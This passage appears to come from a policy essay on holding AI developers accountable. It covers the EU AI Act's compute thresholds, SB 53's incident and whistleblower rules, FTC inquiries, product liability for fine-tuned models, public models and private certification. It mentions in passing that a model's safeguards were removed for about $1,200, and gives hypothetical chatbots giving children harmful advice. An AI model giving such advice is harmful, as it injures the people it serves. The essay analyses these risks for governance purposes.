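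This exemption gives everyone the weights in place of documents that only regulators and customers would have seen. That seems a fair exchange for a small model, but for a powerful one, a regulator needs to know what the developer's own tests showed, which nobody can learn from the weights. The Act therefore withdraws the exemption from models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, so it would fall below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

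The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the change used more than a third of the original's training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ calculations, costing around $4.4 million at the rate used earlier for OLMo 3. Almost no fine-tuning is that large. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200 by Vonk's estimate, so someone could make a model far more dangerous without taking on any of a developer's duties under the Act. Compute is a convenient test because people can measure it in advance, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk.

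Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could take effect within hours for a hosted model, but it would come too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow their approach to managing catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify what it removes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows,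 and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic had no such legal duty for its redactions to METR's assessment.

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026, so one fine would hardly matter to it. A public finding that it had broken its own safety policy might hurt it considerably more.

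The whistleblower rules may be the more useful part of SB 53, because employees know about decisions that leave no trace in a model. Staff who work on critical safety risks can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. However, the danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An employee who knew that a chatbot was advising children to buy alcohol would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

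SB 53 also does not protect the value of an employee's shares. Someone with $10 million of stock would lose $500,000 if their disclosure cut the price by 5%. This is another example of the superstakeholder problem, because the people with the best information can have the most to lose by disclosing it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can investigate AI companies without a special law on AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. If a company ignores such a demand, the FTC can ask a court to enforce it. The parents in the earlier example had no way to make the chatbot's maker answer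 them, but the FTC could compare the company's advertisements with its test records and treat a false promise of safety as deception.

FTC inquiries are an imperfect check on AI developers because the agency chooses whom to investigate, keeps most of what it receives confidential, and usually cannot fine a company for a first act of deception. An administration could also abuse a broad mandate by encouraging an inquiry into a developer that had criticised it. Such abuse would be easier to detect if the FTC published its reasons for opening and closing each case.

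None of the measures in force requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, during which officials could ask for the weights, code and training data. Dario Amodei's proposal of July 2026 would also require tests before release.

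Testing before release is most valuable for open weights, because no one can stop their spread afterward. It would also give outsiders all three things that accountability requires, if the tester could demand answers and refuse approval. Testing would delay releases, and a developer's rivals would have a motive to lobby for tests that it would fail. A fixed deadline for the tester and published pass marks would limit both problems. A law requiring these tests could prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face only if it also covered developers' internal use of their models.

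### Who answers for a modified model

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights for free. A German software company fine-tunes the model to teach chemistry, and this weakens the model's refusals. A publisher puts the result into a homework app under its own name. A 14-year-old asks the app how to make an experiment more impressive, follows its advice and burns her hands.

The AI Act would help her very little. The developer must publish a summary of its training data, but the software company used far too little compute to count as the developer of a new model, so it does not have that duty. The app had to tell pupils they were talking to a machine, and it did. She could complain to a national authority, but none of these duties requires anyone to pay for her treatment.

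Her better claim is for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. She would have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her burns, but not that anyone was careless.

- **The publisher** sold the app under its own name, so the directive treats it as the manufacturer. It is the obvious party to sue.
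- **The software company** supplied a defective component, and may also be liable.
- **The original developer** has the best defence. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the developer can argue that the defect arose later. A court might still have to decide whether a company that gives away weights to attract cloud customers is acting commercially.

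If several of them are liable, she can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and they can settle among themselves who should bear it. A licence term saying that the developer accepts no responsibility does not bind a girl who never agreed to it.

Open weights would make that argument easier to settle. An expert could ask the original model, the fine-tuned version and the complete app the injured person's question 1,000 times each. If they gave the dangerous advice 10, 300 and 320 times respectively, the fine-tuning was probably the main cause. But the expert would need the software company's fine-tuned version, which the company may never have published. Once the injured person has made a plausible case, the directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, courts can presume a defect.

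American law is less settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies and against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on how far responsibility extends up the supply chain.

The publisher should probably be liable first in a case like this, since it chose to offer the app to children and could have tested it. But a small publisher may go bankrupt before it pays. Compulsory insurance would protect the victim, and an insurer would have its own reason to ask how the publisher had tested the model. Liability is harder to assign when an anonymous person removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result. The victim may have nobody to sue except the developer, who will argue, perhaps rightly, that it cannot control what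 strangers do.

### Public models and a research commons

Laws and inspections can restrain companies that build models, but those companies still decide which models exist. Governments can also pay for models of their own, or for a research commons of computers, data and tests that researchers can share without working for a developer.

Switzerland's Apertus shows that a public model is affordable on a modest scale. Training its largest version would cost about $17.7 million, or roughly $2 per Swiss resident, based on its developers' estimate of the computing needed and a price of $2 per chip per hour. That leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models. But a public model can be useful without matching them. A court transcribing hearings, for example, may care more about knowing how a model was made than about having the newest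 one.

Publicly funded developers also answer to existing public institutions. Switzerland's parliament votes on the budget of the universities behind Apertus, and the federal audit office can examine how they spend it. A journalist or opposition politician who asks why the model gives a bad answer in Romansh is owed a reply. DeepSeek's users have no comparable way to hold its developer accountable.

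But politicians can capture a public developer. A minister who approves its budget can hint that the model is too critical of government policy, and its managers may change it without a written order. Suppliers may gain influence too. The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data, began in 2024 with contributions of about $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. These contributions don't show that the companies chose the research, but researchers who depend on donated computing power may hesitate to study the donor.

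Companies might also lobby to keep public models weak. More than a dozen American states have restricted cities from running their own broadband networks, often after lobbying by telecommunications companies. AI developers could similarly argue that public models should stick to basic research and leave useful products to companies. That would resemble Stigler's account of industries using the state to hold back substitutes.

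A simpler danger is that a public project won't get funded. SB 53 set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the cluster can't be built unless legislators separately approve the money. A budget fixed for several years would protect a public project from ministers and donors better than a promise of independence would. Publishing the training data and code would also help, because outsiders could then look for political changes between versions.

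### The case for private governance

Some critics of regulation think governments are too slow to supervise AI and too easy to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies certify developers, while the government authorises and oversees those bodies. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

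The proposal has advantages. Private certifiers could pay enough to hire people who understand the models, and could change their standards within months. Different certifiers could try different methods, and a company that captured one would not have captured them all. The offer of legal protection might also attract developers that would otherwise fight any binding rule.

The proposal's weakness is that developers choose their own certifiers. If one certifier requires three months of tests and another requires three weeks, a company in a hurry will prefer the second, and the first will lose income until it relaxes its standards. The government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority, but officials would need to understand the tests well enough to recognise laxity, which is much of the work the proposal is meant to spare them. Assigning certifiers to developers and paying the certifiers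 from a common fund would remove most of their incentive to be lenient.

The protection would also disadvantage victims. If the model in the earlier hospital example had been certified, the dead patient's family might be unable to sue the developer, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways ordinary people can demand records and seek a penalty. The arrangement would be easier to defend if certified developers paid into a compensation fund and lost the protection whenever they misled their certifier.

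The table compares four of these checks as they mostly work at present.

| Check | Information | Standing to demand an explanation | Power to impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed access with evaluators | Evaluators may see internal records and data on unreleased models, and the public sees what remains after redaction | Only evaluators have it, as far as the company agrees | Bad publicity |
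| Open weights | Anyone can test the released model, but not the company's decisions or unreleased models | None | Bad publicity, and users can switch to a modified copy |
| Fully open release | Anyone can also examine the training data and method | None, unless a public funder requires it | The same as for open weights, with better evidence and an easier fork |
| Legal duties | Whatever the law specifies, though often only officials see it | Officials and courts have it, and the public can usually only complain or sue | Fines, orders and damages, if officials or courts act |
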